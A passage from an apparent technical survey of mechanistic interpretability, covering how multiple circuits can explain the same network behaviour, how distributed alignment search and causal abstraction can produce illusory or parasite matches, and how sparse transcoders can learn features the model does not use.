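The order of two circuits can evidently depend on a few inputs that belong to neither. But the search had up to 50 chances to correct each ranking, and many kinds of small change might flip a close one. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how often restoring signals makes a correct ranking wrong. Restored signals can also give a circuit information it would not have computed, so Geng and colleagues present the procedure as a diagnosis rather than a better score.

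### Every explanation of a tiny network

Several circuits might all get a perfect faithfulness score. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to test exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two input bits is 1.

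They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits made no errors. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both bits are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if we count any activation above 0.25 as "on", but an AND gate if we count only activations above 0.75. These 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

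Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two different ways of building XOR from simpler gates and searching the network for each. They found 159 placements that passed every intervention test, including at least one for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had exactly one. These are undercounts, because the search covered only circuits that left out at least 30% of the network. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer circuit readings, at least up to four gates.

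Some of these explanations may be rough descriptions of the same arithmetic. The neuron in the example above averages its two inputs, and calling it OR or AND leaves out part of what it does. The explanations must all give the same answers for the network, because XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from added noise) and every perfect circuit gets all four right. They give different intermediate steps, and so different predictions of what would happen if someone altered a neuron.

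### Two IOI circuits with few shared edges

Real language models have too many circuits to test them all, but researchers can search for alternatives. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a program to choose edges in GPT-2 small that perform a task by themselves under zero ablation. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges from the first circuit. On IOI this produced one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one in every sentence, yet they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in either circuit. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46.

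After 20 such searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit. Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has no single privileged mechanism for IOI, and that all the alternatives are active when the model runs normally.

However, their results suggest that the circuits share a common core. The 11 shared edges reach over 90% accuracy by themselves. Three edges are enough for 86.7%. They carry information from the input through the first MLP block and one late attention head to the output. When the researchers removed these three edges from the circuits they had found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, close to guessing between two names. When they excluded the three edges from the search, they never found a circuit with more than 80% accuracy.

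Chen and colleagues reply that the core is dispensable if IOI is split into two tasks, according to which name comes first. With the three edges banned, the search found good circuits for each order separately. But if the giver is always the second person named, a circuit can give the right answers without doing the task, by always choosing the first name. The explanation "it reads x2" has the same problem when two bits always agree. Success on one order therefore doesn't show that the circuit is an alternative mechanism for IOI.

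The standard for a good circuit was also lenient, because a circuit only had to rank the right name above the wrong one, whatever probability it gave to other words. When the researchers searched with another method, Edge Pruning, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had an overlap of 0.064 if the search aimed only at the right name, and 0.340 if it had to match the network's whole output distribution. The two original circuits also share many more components than edges, so they differ mainly in wiring. Because zero ablation gives components unusual inputs, a circuit that works under it need not be one that the intact network uses.

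Chen and colleagues support their conclusion with a theorem based on counting. A network has far more sets of edges than distinguishable effects on its output, so some sets with few edges in common must have nearly the same effect. The proof treats the effects of edges as approximately additive, which is doubtful when more than 95% of the edges have been removed. It also assumes that each circuit's output stays close to the full network's, which is most of what faithfulness requires. The theorem makes alternative circuits plausible but doesn't show that GPT-2 contains them.

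### When the search is unstable

Different circuits can also come from a noisy search. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation in GPT-2 small and two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They drew 100 new datasets at random from the same prompts, allowing repeats, and used each one to search for a circuit. The average overlap between two circuits was 0.561. Some of the disagreement reflects real variation between prompts. When they measured each edge's effect exactly in GPT-2 small, its standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean, whereas with EAP's estimates it often exceeded the mean.

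Changing the settings had a larger effect. On IOI in one Llama model, the circuit from one search method had an overlap of only 0.071 with the most typical circuit. But the circuits in that comparison had between 3 and 12 edges and gave a different answer from the network on at least 69% of prompts. Circuits this poor are not evidence that several good ones exist. Méloux and colleagues say that instability could come from noise or approximation error, and doesn't prove that several circuits fit the data equally well. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets.

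*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces the variation to three sources, one of which is imprecise scoring of edges. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by an average gradient, even if the activation changed only where the gradient was zero. Suppose the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from corrupted to clean input and 0 for the second half, and an activation stays at 0 in the first half, then rises to 4 in the second. EAP-IG gives it a score of 4 × 0.5 = 2, although its rise has no effect on the output. The paper's method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change at that step and gives 1 × 0 + 0 × 4 = 0. Repeated searches with CEAP agreed with each other at least as well as those with EAP-IG, and often better.

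Rephrasing the prompts can also change the circuit, and better scoring doesn't prevent this. In GPT-2 small, sentence templates for choosing a singular or plural verb fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common. Rai and colleagues likewise found that variants of a task can need different circuits. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task with countless possible phrasings. Models trained to be sparse, with most parameters set to zero, did not solve the problem, because their circuits overlapped more across different tasks as well as across templates.

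The third source is the faithfulness score itself, which can vary widely between prompts even if a researcher finds a separate circuit for each one. On one prompt, the score differed from its ideal value of 1 by 20. Extreme scores occurred mostly on prompts where the score's denominator was close to zero, though the actual gap between circuit and network tended to be smaller on those prompts.

### Whether many valid circuits are a problem

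A researcher could find one valid circuit or many in the same model, depending partly on the size of the components chosen. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits at two scales in five language models. Circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent across examples of a task, but also largely the same across unrelated tasks. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied from one example to the next.

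The number of alternative circuits also depends on how much a circuit has to explain. Chen and colleagues found circuits without the three core edges that worked for each order of names separately, but none that worked for both. Their circuits also became more alike when they had to match the whole output. In the tiny networks, there were fewer explanations as the number of gates rose to four. The network's confidence may also matter. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models and reports more alternatives for uncertain answers than for confident ones.

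Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic answer that several explanations are acceptable if each predicts or controls the network well enough. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations start from different quantities but predict the same motions. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out.

When the goal is to predict outputs, a tie between circuits matters only if they disagree on an input the network will receive. A researcher who finds such an input can run the network on it and discard the circuit whose output doesn't match. Makou and colleagues found that circuits from repeated searches were nearly interchangeable on the prompts they tested, so choosing one at random would have made little difference on those prompts.

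Someone who wants to change the network needs to know about the alternative circuits even if they all predict the same outputs. When Chen and colleagues removed any one of the three core edges from the otherwise intact GPT-2, its accuracy on IOI stayed at 99.8% or higher, but it fell to about 31% when they removed any two.

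## Matching a network to an algorithm, and how interventions can be fooled

Finding a circuit shows which components matter for a task, but not what they compute. To find out, researchers often start from a complete algorithm, with named variables and steps, and look for those variables in the network's activations. They judge the match by causal abstraction, a standard from Geiger and colleagues under which an intervention on the algorithm must have the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the network. This standard becomes less strict as researchers get more freedom to choose the corresponding intervention.

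### Swapping one variable

One test task presents two pairs of items, and the correct answer is "true" if the items match in both pairs or in neither. An algorithm could compute L, whether the first pair matches, and R, whether the second pair matches, then output whether L equals R.

| Input | L | R | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: A, A, B, C | true | false | false |
| Source: D, E, F, F | false | true | false |
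| Base, with L from the source | false | false | true |

A researcher who thinks a network works this way must find the part of its activations that stands for L, then copy it from the source run into the base run. The output should change to "true". This is a demanding test because neither run gives that answer by itself.

Causal abstraction also requires the algorithm and the network to agree without interventions. But *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even agreement after every swap doesn't determine where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, assigns each variable its own non-overlapping block of neurons.

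### Distributed alignment search

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so it may not have a separate block of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for directions in the activations instead.

1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables and a place in the network, such as the residual stream at one layer and token. Decide how many dimensions the variable should occupy.
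2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record the activations at that place.
3. Rotate both sets of activations into new coordinates. Replace the base run's first few coordinates, which stand for the variable, with the source run's, then rotate back.
4. Let the rest of the network run, and compare its output with the algorithm's output after the same swap.
5. Adjust the rotation, but not the network, to make the algorithm's answer more probable. Repeat over many pairs of inputs.

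The rotation is an alignment map, a learned function that matches parts of a network's activations to the variables of a proposed algorithm. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the result as a set of perpendicular subspaces, one for each variable and one for activity that doesn't affect the behaviour. In the original method, researchers had to find the right number of dimensions by hand. A later version, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns that number too.

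If the variable occupies a single direction v of length 1, step 3 amounts to

patched activation = base + (v · source − v · base) × v

where v · base measures how far the base activation extends along v. The swap changes the activation along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v alone.

The usual measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap / all pairs tested

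With two equally common answers, guessing gives an IIA of about 50%. Méloux and colleagues explain that a perfect score on every variable means all possible interventions have the same effect in the algorithm and the network. In practice, researchers test a sample of pairs and usually swap in only values that some real input produces.

The original experiments found perfect alignments for two variables. One recorded whether two items were equal, and the researchers could not break it down any further. The other recorded whether one word entails another, as "poodle" entails "dog", but it broke down into representations of the words themselves. A perfect alignment therefore doesn't show whether the network has computed a conclusion or only stored the information needed to reach one.

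### A direction that works without carrying the signal

The search in step 5 rewards any direction that produces the right output after a swap. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a direction need not carry the signal in normal operation. Their smallest example is a network that takes a number x and computes three hidden values:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

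output = 2 × h2 + h3

The output always equals x, which reaches it through h3. The value h1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The value h2 could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant.

Suppose the base run has x = 1 and the source run has x = 3.

| Part copied from the source run | Hidden values afterwards | Output |
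|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| The direction (h1 + h2)/√2 | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

The last row follows from the swap formula with v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The base run has a component of 1/√2 along v, and the source run has 3/√2. Multiplying the difference, 2/√2, by v gives (1, 1, 0), and adding this to the base run's (1, 0, 1) gives (2, 1, 1). The output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as if the researcher had copied h3.

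The swap succeeds because h1 differs between the two runs and h2 turns that difference into an effect. The swap also sets h2 to 1, a value no input produces.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. According to Wang and colleagues, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the giver's name came first or second, and later heads use this to pick the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction carrying the position of the names, once in that block's hidden activations and once in the residual stream after layer 8.

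They measured how much each swap reduced the logit difference between the right name and the giver's name. A reduction of 0% means the swap had no effect, and one above 100% means the model on average came to prefer the giver's name, which was the aim of the swap.

| Part copied | MLP block in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
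| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP block has 3,072 hidden values, which its last step compresses to 768. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations therefore can't affect anything later. Removing the part of the learned direction in the MLP block that lay in those dimensions eliminated most of the direction's effect, although that part did nothing by itself. Copying all of the block's activations even made the model slightly more confident in the right name.

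No dimension of the residual stream is strictly disconnected, so the researchers tested the direction DAS found there by removing the part of it that the three main name-copying heads ignore. Most of the effect remained, which suggests that the network really uses this direction, unlike the illusory one DAS found in the other location.

The illusion appeared on test prompts with different names, objects, places and templates from the training prompts, so it did not depend on memorised sentences. The researchers also found a direction in the MLP block with an even stronger effect after replacing its weights with random numbers. In a separate experiment on facts, they found directions that could make a larger model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the effect again disappeared without the disconnected part.

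### The reply, and the choice of axes

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They show that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it, so the test can reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. A real representation may also lie partly in dimensions that later layers ignore, so a direction that relies on those dimensions isn't necessarily unfaithful.

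The tiny network shows why this is hard to settle. Its hidden values extend x/√2 along v, and its output weights extend √2 along v, so the contribution of v to the output is

x/√2 × √2 = x

The direction v supplies the entire output, because the other two perpendicular directions cancel, with h3 adding x and (h1 − h2)/√2 subtracting x. Someone who started with these axes could call v the carrier of the signal. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that rotating the axes lets v take over the role of h3.

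They argue that the same move isn't possible in a real transformer, because the rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP block and the residual stream. It would also require almost every MLP block between two communicating components to contain a pair of signals that normally cancel, which they find implausible. The experiment with random weights supports their argument, because training can't have built a mechanism for names into randomly drawn weights.

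The two sides are not far apart. The reply credits the examples with advancing the field. Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the original paper.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

In the residual stream, copying the learned direction had a larger effect than copying everything (140.7% against 123.6%), even though the full copy includes that direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. When a researcher splits an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part add up to approximately the effect of copying the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction.

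The tiny network is linear, so the sum is exact. One example is the direction (h1 + h2 + h3)/√3, again with x = 1 in the base run and x = 3 in the source run.

| Part copied | Hidden values afterwards | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | (3, 0, 3) | 3 | +2 |
| The direction (h1 + h2 + h3)/√3 | (7/3, 4/3, 7/3) | 5 | +4 |
| Everything except that direction | (5/3, −4/3, 5/3) | −1 | −2 |

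The output of 5 differs more from the base run's answer than the source run's output does. If training rewards a larger effect, it will select this direction over h3, even though h3 gives the right answer.

DAS usually trains on cross-entropy, a score that keeps improving as the model gives the required answer a higher probability. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore expected DAS to favour exaggerated directions. On CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, the published scores for DAS are typically two to three times those for copying the whole activation.

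They tested the idea at the last point before the output, where copying the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. For movie reviews that call for "great" or "terrible", a learned direction in a small Qwen model had 3.0 times that effect. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. They then changed only the training objective, training the direction to match the effect of replacing the input rather than to maximise its effect. Across fourteen models, the direction's effect fell from far above that of replacing the input to close to it.

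Inside the network, DAS also had a larger effect than the full copy at most of the places tested, including places where the full copy had no significant effect. This may not show up in IIA, which measures only whether the network's answer is correct after the swap. If the full copy already changes the answer, an exaggerated effect scores the same as an accurate one.

Comparing the effect of copying a learned direction with the effect of copying everything would expose the illusion in GPT-2's MLP block, where the effects were 46.7% and −8% respectively. The comparison would miss the illusion in the tiny network, because copying the direction (h1 + h2)/√2 and copying everything both give an output of 3. A direction is suspect if copying it has a larger effect than copying everything, but an effect of the right size doesn't show that the direction is faithful.

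### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that DAS can produce an illusion without a disconnected or dormant direction. It can join two directions that the network may use for unrelated purposes, one that separates the inputs into groups and one that steers the output. The researchers call this combination a parasite feature.

In their main example, the proposed algorithm is deliberately absurd. It gives masculine subjects a singular verb and feminine subjects a plural one. English verbs agree with the subject's number, not its gender, so "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter" both take "is".

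An intervention could appear to confirm this. Suppose an activation has two values, g and n. The value g is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. The network chooses the verb using only n, making it singular when n is below 0 and plural when n is above 0. Both subjects are singular, so the man gives (−1, −1) and the woman gives (1, −1).

A rotation reads a difference between two runs along some direction and writes it back along the same direction. A more flexible linear map can read along one direction, r, and write along another, w:

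patched activation = base + (r · source − r · base) × w

Let r be (1, 0), which reads gender, and let w be (1, 2), which also changes number. Copying from the woman to the man gives

(−1, −1) + 2 × (1, 2) = (1, 3)

Now n is 3, so the network outputs "are". Copying from one man to another changes nothing, because g is the same for both. The intervention makes gender appear to control the verb, but the map created that connection.

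Rotations can also be fooled, though less easily. Swapping along the direction halfway between g and n gives (0, 0), which is on the border between singular and plural. If g were −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, the same rotation would give (0, 2) and a plural verb.

Sutter and colleagues prove a general version for linear maps. It requires one direction that separates the two groups of inputs and another that steers the output, but the two directions can be unrelated. The groups must also be compact and far enough apart for the map to move activations between groups across the steering threshold without disturbing swaps within a group. A second theorem gives stricter conditions under which a rotation is enough.

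### Gender, verbs and carrying the one

Sutter and colleagues compared ordinary rotations with maps that could also stretch two of the rotated dimensions. They trained the maps for the gender rule on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 new pairs. In Pythia-1b, a model that handles agreement well, the more flexible map worked across layers and worked best at layer 4.

They also ran the test on other models and reported how much a swap raised the odds of the form the rule required, "is" or "are", over the other. At its best layer in Qwen2-1.5b, the flexible map multiplied those odds by about 17 and the rotation by about 8. In GPT-2 medium, the two did about equally well, multiplying the odds by 12 and 13. The flexible map multiplied the odds by about 74 when Sutter and colleagues used it in Pythia-1b for genuine agreement in number.

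Running the model is enough to reject the gender rule, because the model writes "is" after "the woman". A causal abstraction must also match the network when nobody intervenes, so the rule fails the full definition. Sutter and colleagues call this kind of parasite benign because no researcher would propose it.

Addition is a more serious case, because the proposed algorithm gives the right answers. To add 27 and 64, a person adds 7 and 4, carries a one, and includes it in the sum of the tens. A published benchmark suggests that language models may also use a carry variable. If so, copying its value from "18 plus 11", where there is nothing to carry, should change the model's answer to "27 plus 64" from 91 to 81.

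Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of such sums right, but rotations failed to find a carry variable in it. The flexible map produced the required changes with high accuracy and worked best at layer 20. Sutter and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that the map had found the model's own carry variable.

- They trained new maps to make the same carry variable change the answer by some other amount, from 1 to 9. Every one of these maps succeeded at least 96.6% of the time, although a carry that adds 7 makes no sense.
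- They removed the two dimensions that the original map used. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%.
- They moved activations to points all over the plane formed by those two dimensions. Whether a sum involved a carry varied along one diagonal of the plane, while the change in the answer depended on position along the other. For genuine agreement in number, the direction that separated the sentences also changed the verb.

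The trials with other amounts are the most persuasive, because they show that the method would have succeeded whether or not the model used a carry. The ablation is weaker evidence, since other components may have compensated. Llama-3.1-8B may still represent a carry variable in a way that linear maps can't find. Sutter and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to define exactly when two directions in a network are independent.

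### Any algorithm can fit

Rotations and other linear maps can combine activations only in limited ways. Causal abstraction doesn't require maps to be linear, and some networks may represent variables in more complicated ways. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, proves that without the restriction to linear maps, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions.

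1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs give different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable of the algorithm a place.
5. The network solves the task.

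The theorem covers the version of causal abstraction that most researchers use, which swaps in only values that real inputs produce. Sutter and colleagues consider the conditions reasonable for modern networks, though they note that the second and third can fail in some settings.

Roughly, the result holds because the map can act as a lookup table. By condition 2, the activations still identify both inputs. A swap joins part of the code for one input to part of the code for another, and most of these combinations never arise in normal operation. The map can therefore turn each combination into an activation that gives the algorithm's answer, and condition 3 guarantees that such an activation exists. Because the map itself computes the answer, the match gives no evidence about how the network computes it.

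Sutter and colleagues showed the practical effect in an experiment with a known answer. They trained small networks on a logical task that two different algorithms can solve, and forced each network to store one algorithm's variables in its second layer. The table gives the approximate IIA at that layer for linear maps.

| Algorithm the network learned | IIA for that algorithm | IIA for the other algorithm |
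|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | 100% | 75% |
| And-Or | 100% | 65% |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm in both networks. With the extra flexibility of non-linear maps, the two algorithms scored almost the same in the first network and both scored perfectly in the second, so researchers could no longer use the scores to tell which algorithm each network used.

Researchers had a similar argument about probes, because a powerful probe can learn to compute a property that the network never uses. Sutter and colleagues observe that that debate produced several proposals but never settled how powerful a probe should be.

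### Perfect scores on untrained models

Sutter and colleagues then used the IOI task and four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded whether the first or second person named was the giver. They trained alignment maps on a million swaps, each of which exchanged half of the model's dimensions at a middle layer.

Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models of all four sizes, before any training. The theorem doesn't cover the untrained models, because they don't solve the task and so fail condition 5. The experiment therefore shows that empty matches are possible even where the theorem doesn't guarantee them.

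The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training. Simpler non-linear maps reached perfect scores only later. Linear maps followed the model's progress more closely and came near a perfect score only at the end of training. But they too sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

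The method didn't always find a match. When the search was repeated on five versions of the largest model, each trained from a different random start, it failed on one. In a separate experiment, none of the maps did better than about 50% for an algorithm that copied the first item in the matching task. The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it.

### Testing the map on new names

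The test sentences in the main IOI experiment were new, but the names in them could appear in the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the fully trained model, non-linear maps still scored perfectly and linear maps did reasonably well.

Testing a map on new names may help rule out empty matches. Nothing has made an untrained network represent the order of people in the same way for every name, so a map for it probably has to learn how particular names affect the activations. A trained network can represent order in a way that is shared across names. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should play a crucial part in this kind of analysis, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that a map will work on new inputs.

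The choice of new inputs matters because the map for the untrained model worked on new sentences and failed only on new names, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed the problem. The researchers tried new names only on the largest model. They didn't report whether the matches for the two smaller models, which were fully trained but couldn't do the task, would also fail on new names.

Generalising to new inputs also doesn't show by itself that an explanation is faithful. The illusory direction in GPT-2's MLP block worked on sentences with new names, places and templates, and the map for the carry variable worked on 1,000 new sums. In another experiment from *Parasite Features*, a map made a review's topic control its sentiment, so that copying "breakfast" into a favourable sentence about a concert pushed Llama-3.1-8B towards "negative". Such swaps multiplied the odds of the required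 answer by about 37 on nouns and adjectives that the map had not seen in training.

These maps don't have to memorise anything. The model distinguishes food from entertainment, including foods that were not in the map's training data, and it has a direction that changes how it classifies a review. Both facts hold for new inputs, so a map that joins them will keep working on new inputs. Testing more sentences therefore can't reveal that the model itself never connects the two.

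To detect that, researchers need evidence about how the network normally works. They can remove the supposed variable and see whether the network still does the task, or check whether the same kind of map works equally well with a variable that makes no sense. They can also try the procedure on a random network, or see whether the variable predicts the trained network's mistakes.

### What defenders of causal abstraction can accept

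The theorem shows that causal abstraction means little without some limit on the maps, but it doesn't show that causal abstraction is false. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), which defends the approach, treats the question of linear maps as part of the larger question of which operations on a network should count as evidence that it implements an algorithm. On this view, allowing arbitrary maps sets too low a standard of evidence, so uninformative matches are to be expected.

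The defence also has some empirical support. As of 2025, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported no known example of a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. If such variables are rare, restricting the search to linear maps would miss little. But small networks trained to repeat sequences can store information in clearly non-linear ways, and researchers have debated a similar case in a model trained on the board game Othello. *Parasite Features* cites a growing number of results that point to more complex representations.

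The theorem would no longer apply if only linear maps were allowed, and linear maps worked well in the small networks with known algorithms. But linear maps can still find parasite features. Allowing only rotations would rule out more of these features, but not the illusion in GPT-2 or the gender rule in GPT-2 medium.

Tighter limits on the map can also cause researchers to miss a variable that the model does use. When rotations failed to find a carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B, the model might have lacked one, or it might have stored it in a form that rotations can't isolate. Sutter and colleagues see no general way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. They advise researchers to decide case by case, and to use linear maps when they have independent reasons to expect linear representations.

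## Sparse replacement networks that reach the right output by the wrong route

An alignment search starts from a proposed algorithm, and nobody has one for most of what a language model does. Researchers can instead train a sparse network to split the model's activity into parts, then work out what each part does. Some of these networks only describe the activations, while others replace part of the model's computation and can produce the right output by steps the model doesn't take.

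### Describing activations and replacing a computation

Single neurons rarely make good parts, because many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: a network can represent more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons and letting features share them. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It computes features f from the activations x, then rebuilds x from them:

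f = ReLU(E × x + b)

rebuilt x = D × f + c

ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Each feature reads one direction in the activations (a row of E) and writes one direction (a column of D). Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise

squared error of the rebuilt x + λ × sum of the feature activations

A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the rebuilt activations less accurate.

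A transcoder has the same form but a different target. It predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, so researchers can use it in place of the block. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used this to trace circuits through MLP blocks. With sparse autoencoders, the influence of an early feature on a later one passes through a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response, so it changes from text to text. Between two transcoder features at the same token, the direct influence is simple:

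contribution = activation of the early feature × (its write direction · the later feature's read direction)

The second factor depends only on the weights, so it is the same for any text. If it is 0.5 and the early feature has an activation of 3, the contribution is 1.5. Researchers can therefore learn something about a feature from the weights alone. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the tokens with the strongest direct influence included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggested the feature responds to Polish surnames. In a blind comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 sparse autoencoder features.

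Olah argues that researchers, himself included, underestimated how big a change it was to move from sparse autoencoders to transcoders. A sparse autoencoder represents a model's activations. If its features are readable and it reconstructs the activations well, it shows what they contain, even if the model's computation is hard to follow in those terms. A transcoder is meant to describe how a layer gets from its input to its output, and it can predict every output in its training data while getting that wrong. Working one layer at a time limits how far the transcoder's mechanism can differ from the model's, just as two sorting algorithms that had to hold the same list after every step would probably be the same algorithm. But the mechanisms can still differ within a single layer.

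### A feature for an input that the layer never memorised

Olah shows this with a layer that computes absolute values. For each entry of its input, the output is

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The training inputs are lists in which each entry is either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1. Transcoders trained on these lists learned almost exactly the same method as the layer, with one feature for the positive side of each entry and one for the negative side.

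Olah then replaced about 5% of the inputs with the same list, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...). The transcoder learned an extra feature that responds to p and outputs p. The layer has no such feature, because it handles each entry separately and treats p like any other input.

To see what such a feature gets right and wrong, suppose it acts alone and outputs p × ReLU(p · x − 2). The table gives the first three entries.

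| Input | Output of the layer | Output of the false feature |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

On p itself the feature is exact, and it replaces three active features with one, which lowers the sparsity penalty. Olah's trained transcoder still had features for the three separate entries, but they had rotated so that p no longer activated them. The whole transcoder would therefore probably do better on the last two inputs than this feature alone.

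False features of this kind need both repetition in the data and pressure to be sparse. When Olah varied the two, their product determined how strongly the transcoder memorised p. Internet text contains plenty of repetition, such as software licences, but language models very likely memorise some of it, so a feature for a licence may be faithful. A researcher can't tell from the transcoder alone. Olah calls the note preliminary, and it doesn't measure how common false features are in real models.

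### Matching slopes as well as outputs

The false feature gives the right output at p but responds wrongly to small changes in the input. If the first entry falls slightly, the layer lowers only its first output, while the false feature lowers all three. The Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes with each input, shows this difference. For the three entries at p, the layer's Jacobian has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, while the false feature's has 1s everywhere.

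Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds a penalty to the transcoder's training:

‖J of the layer − J of the transcoder‖²

This penalty is the sum of the squared differences between entries. At p, it is 6 for the false feature, because six entries are wrong by 1, and 0 for a faithful transcoder.

Comparing whole Jacobians would take a great deal of computation, because each has almost 590,000 entries for a block with 768 inputs and 768 outputs. A training program can instead draw a random vector v and compare only how the outputs change when the input moves along v, which needs far less. The average of ‖(J of the layer − J of the transcoder) × v‖² over many draws is proportional to the full penalty. If each entry of v is 1 or −1 at random, the false feature gives 12 when all three signs agree (a quarter of the time) and 4 otherwise. The average is 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 4 = 6, the same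 as before.

With this penalty the feature for p disappeared, although the features for the three entries stayed slightly rotated. The penalty should work on a single ReLU layer because the layer's Jacobian is a sum over its active neurons, each contributing its input weights multiplied by its output weights. Comparing Jacobians on many inputs therefore compares which weights act together and when, and ignores differences that don't matter, such as the order of the neurons.

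Olah describes two problems. First, a transcoder can use large weights to lower the penalty on Jacobian mismatch without removing the false feature. For example, a feature might compute ReLU(10x − 9.99) and multiply the result by 0.1. At x = 1 its activation is 0.01 and it adds only 0.001 to the output, but it adds 1 to the slope. The transcoder could use such features to correct its Jacobian while its outputs still come from the false feature. A sparsity penalty based on total activation barely penalises these features. A penalty closer to a count of active features, like Olah's, helps considerably.

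The second problem is superposition. If a feature occupies ten neurons that also represent other features, activating it makes the layer slightly sensitive to those other features. These sensitivities are by-products of sharing neurons, and a transcoder that matched the Jacobian perfectly would have to reproduce them. Olah therefore expects the best match to be imperfect, which leaves open how close it should be. The experiment also used only the absolute-value layer, so it doesn't show that Jacobian matching works in a language model.

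### Cross-layer transcoders and skipped steps

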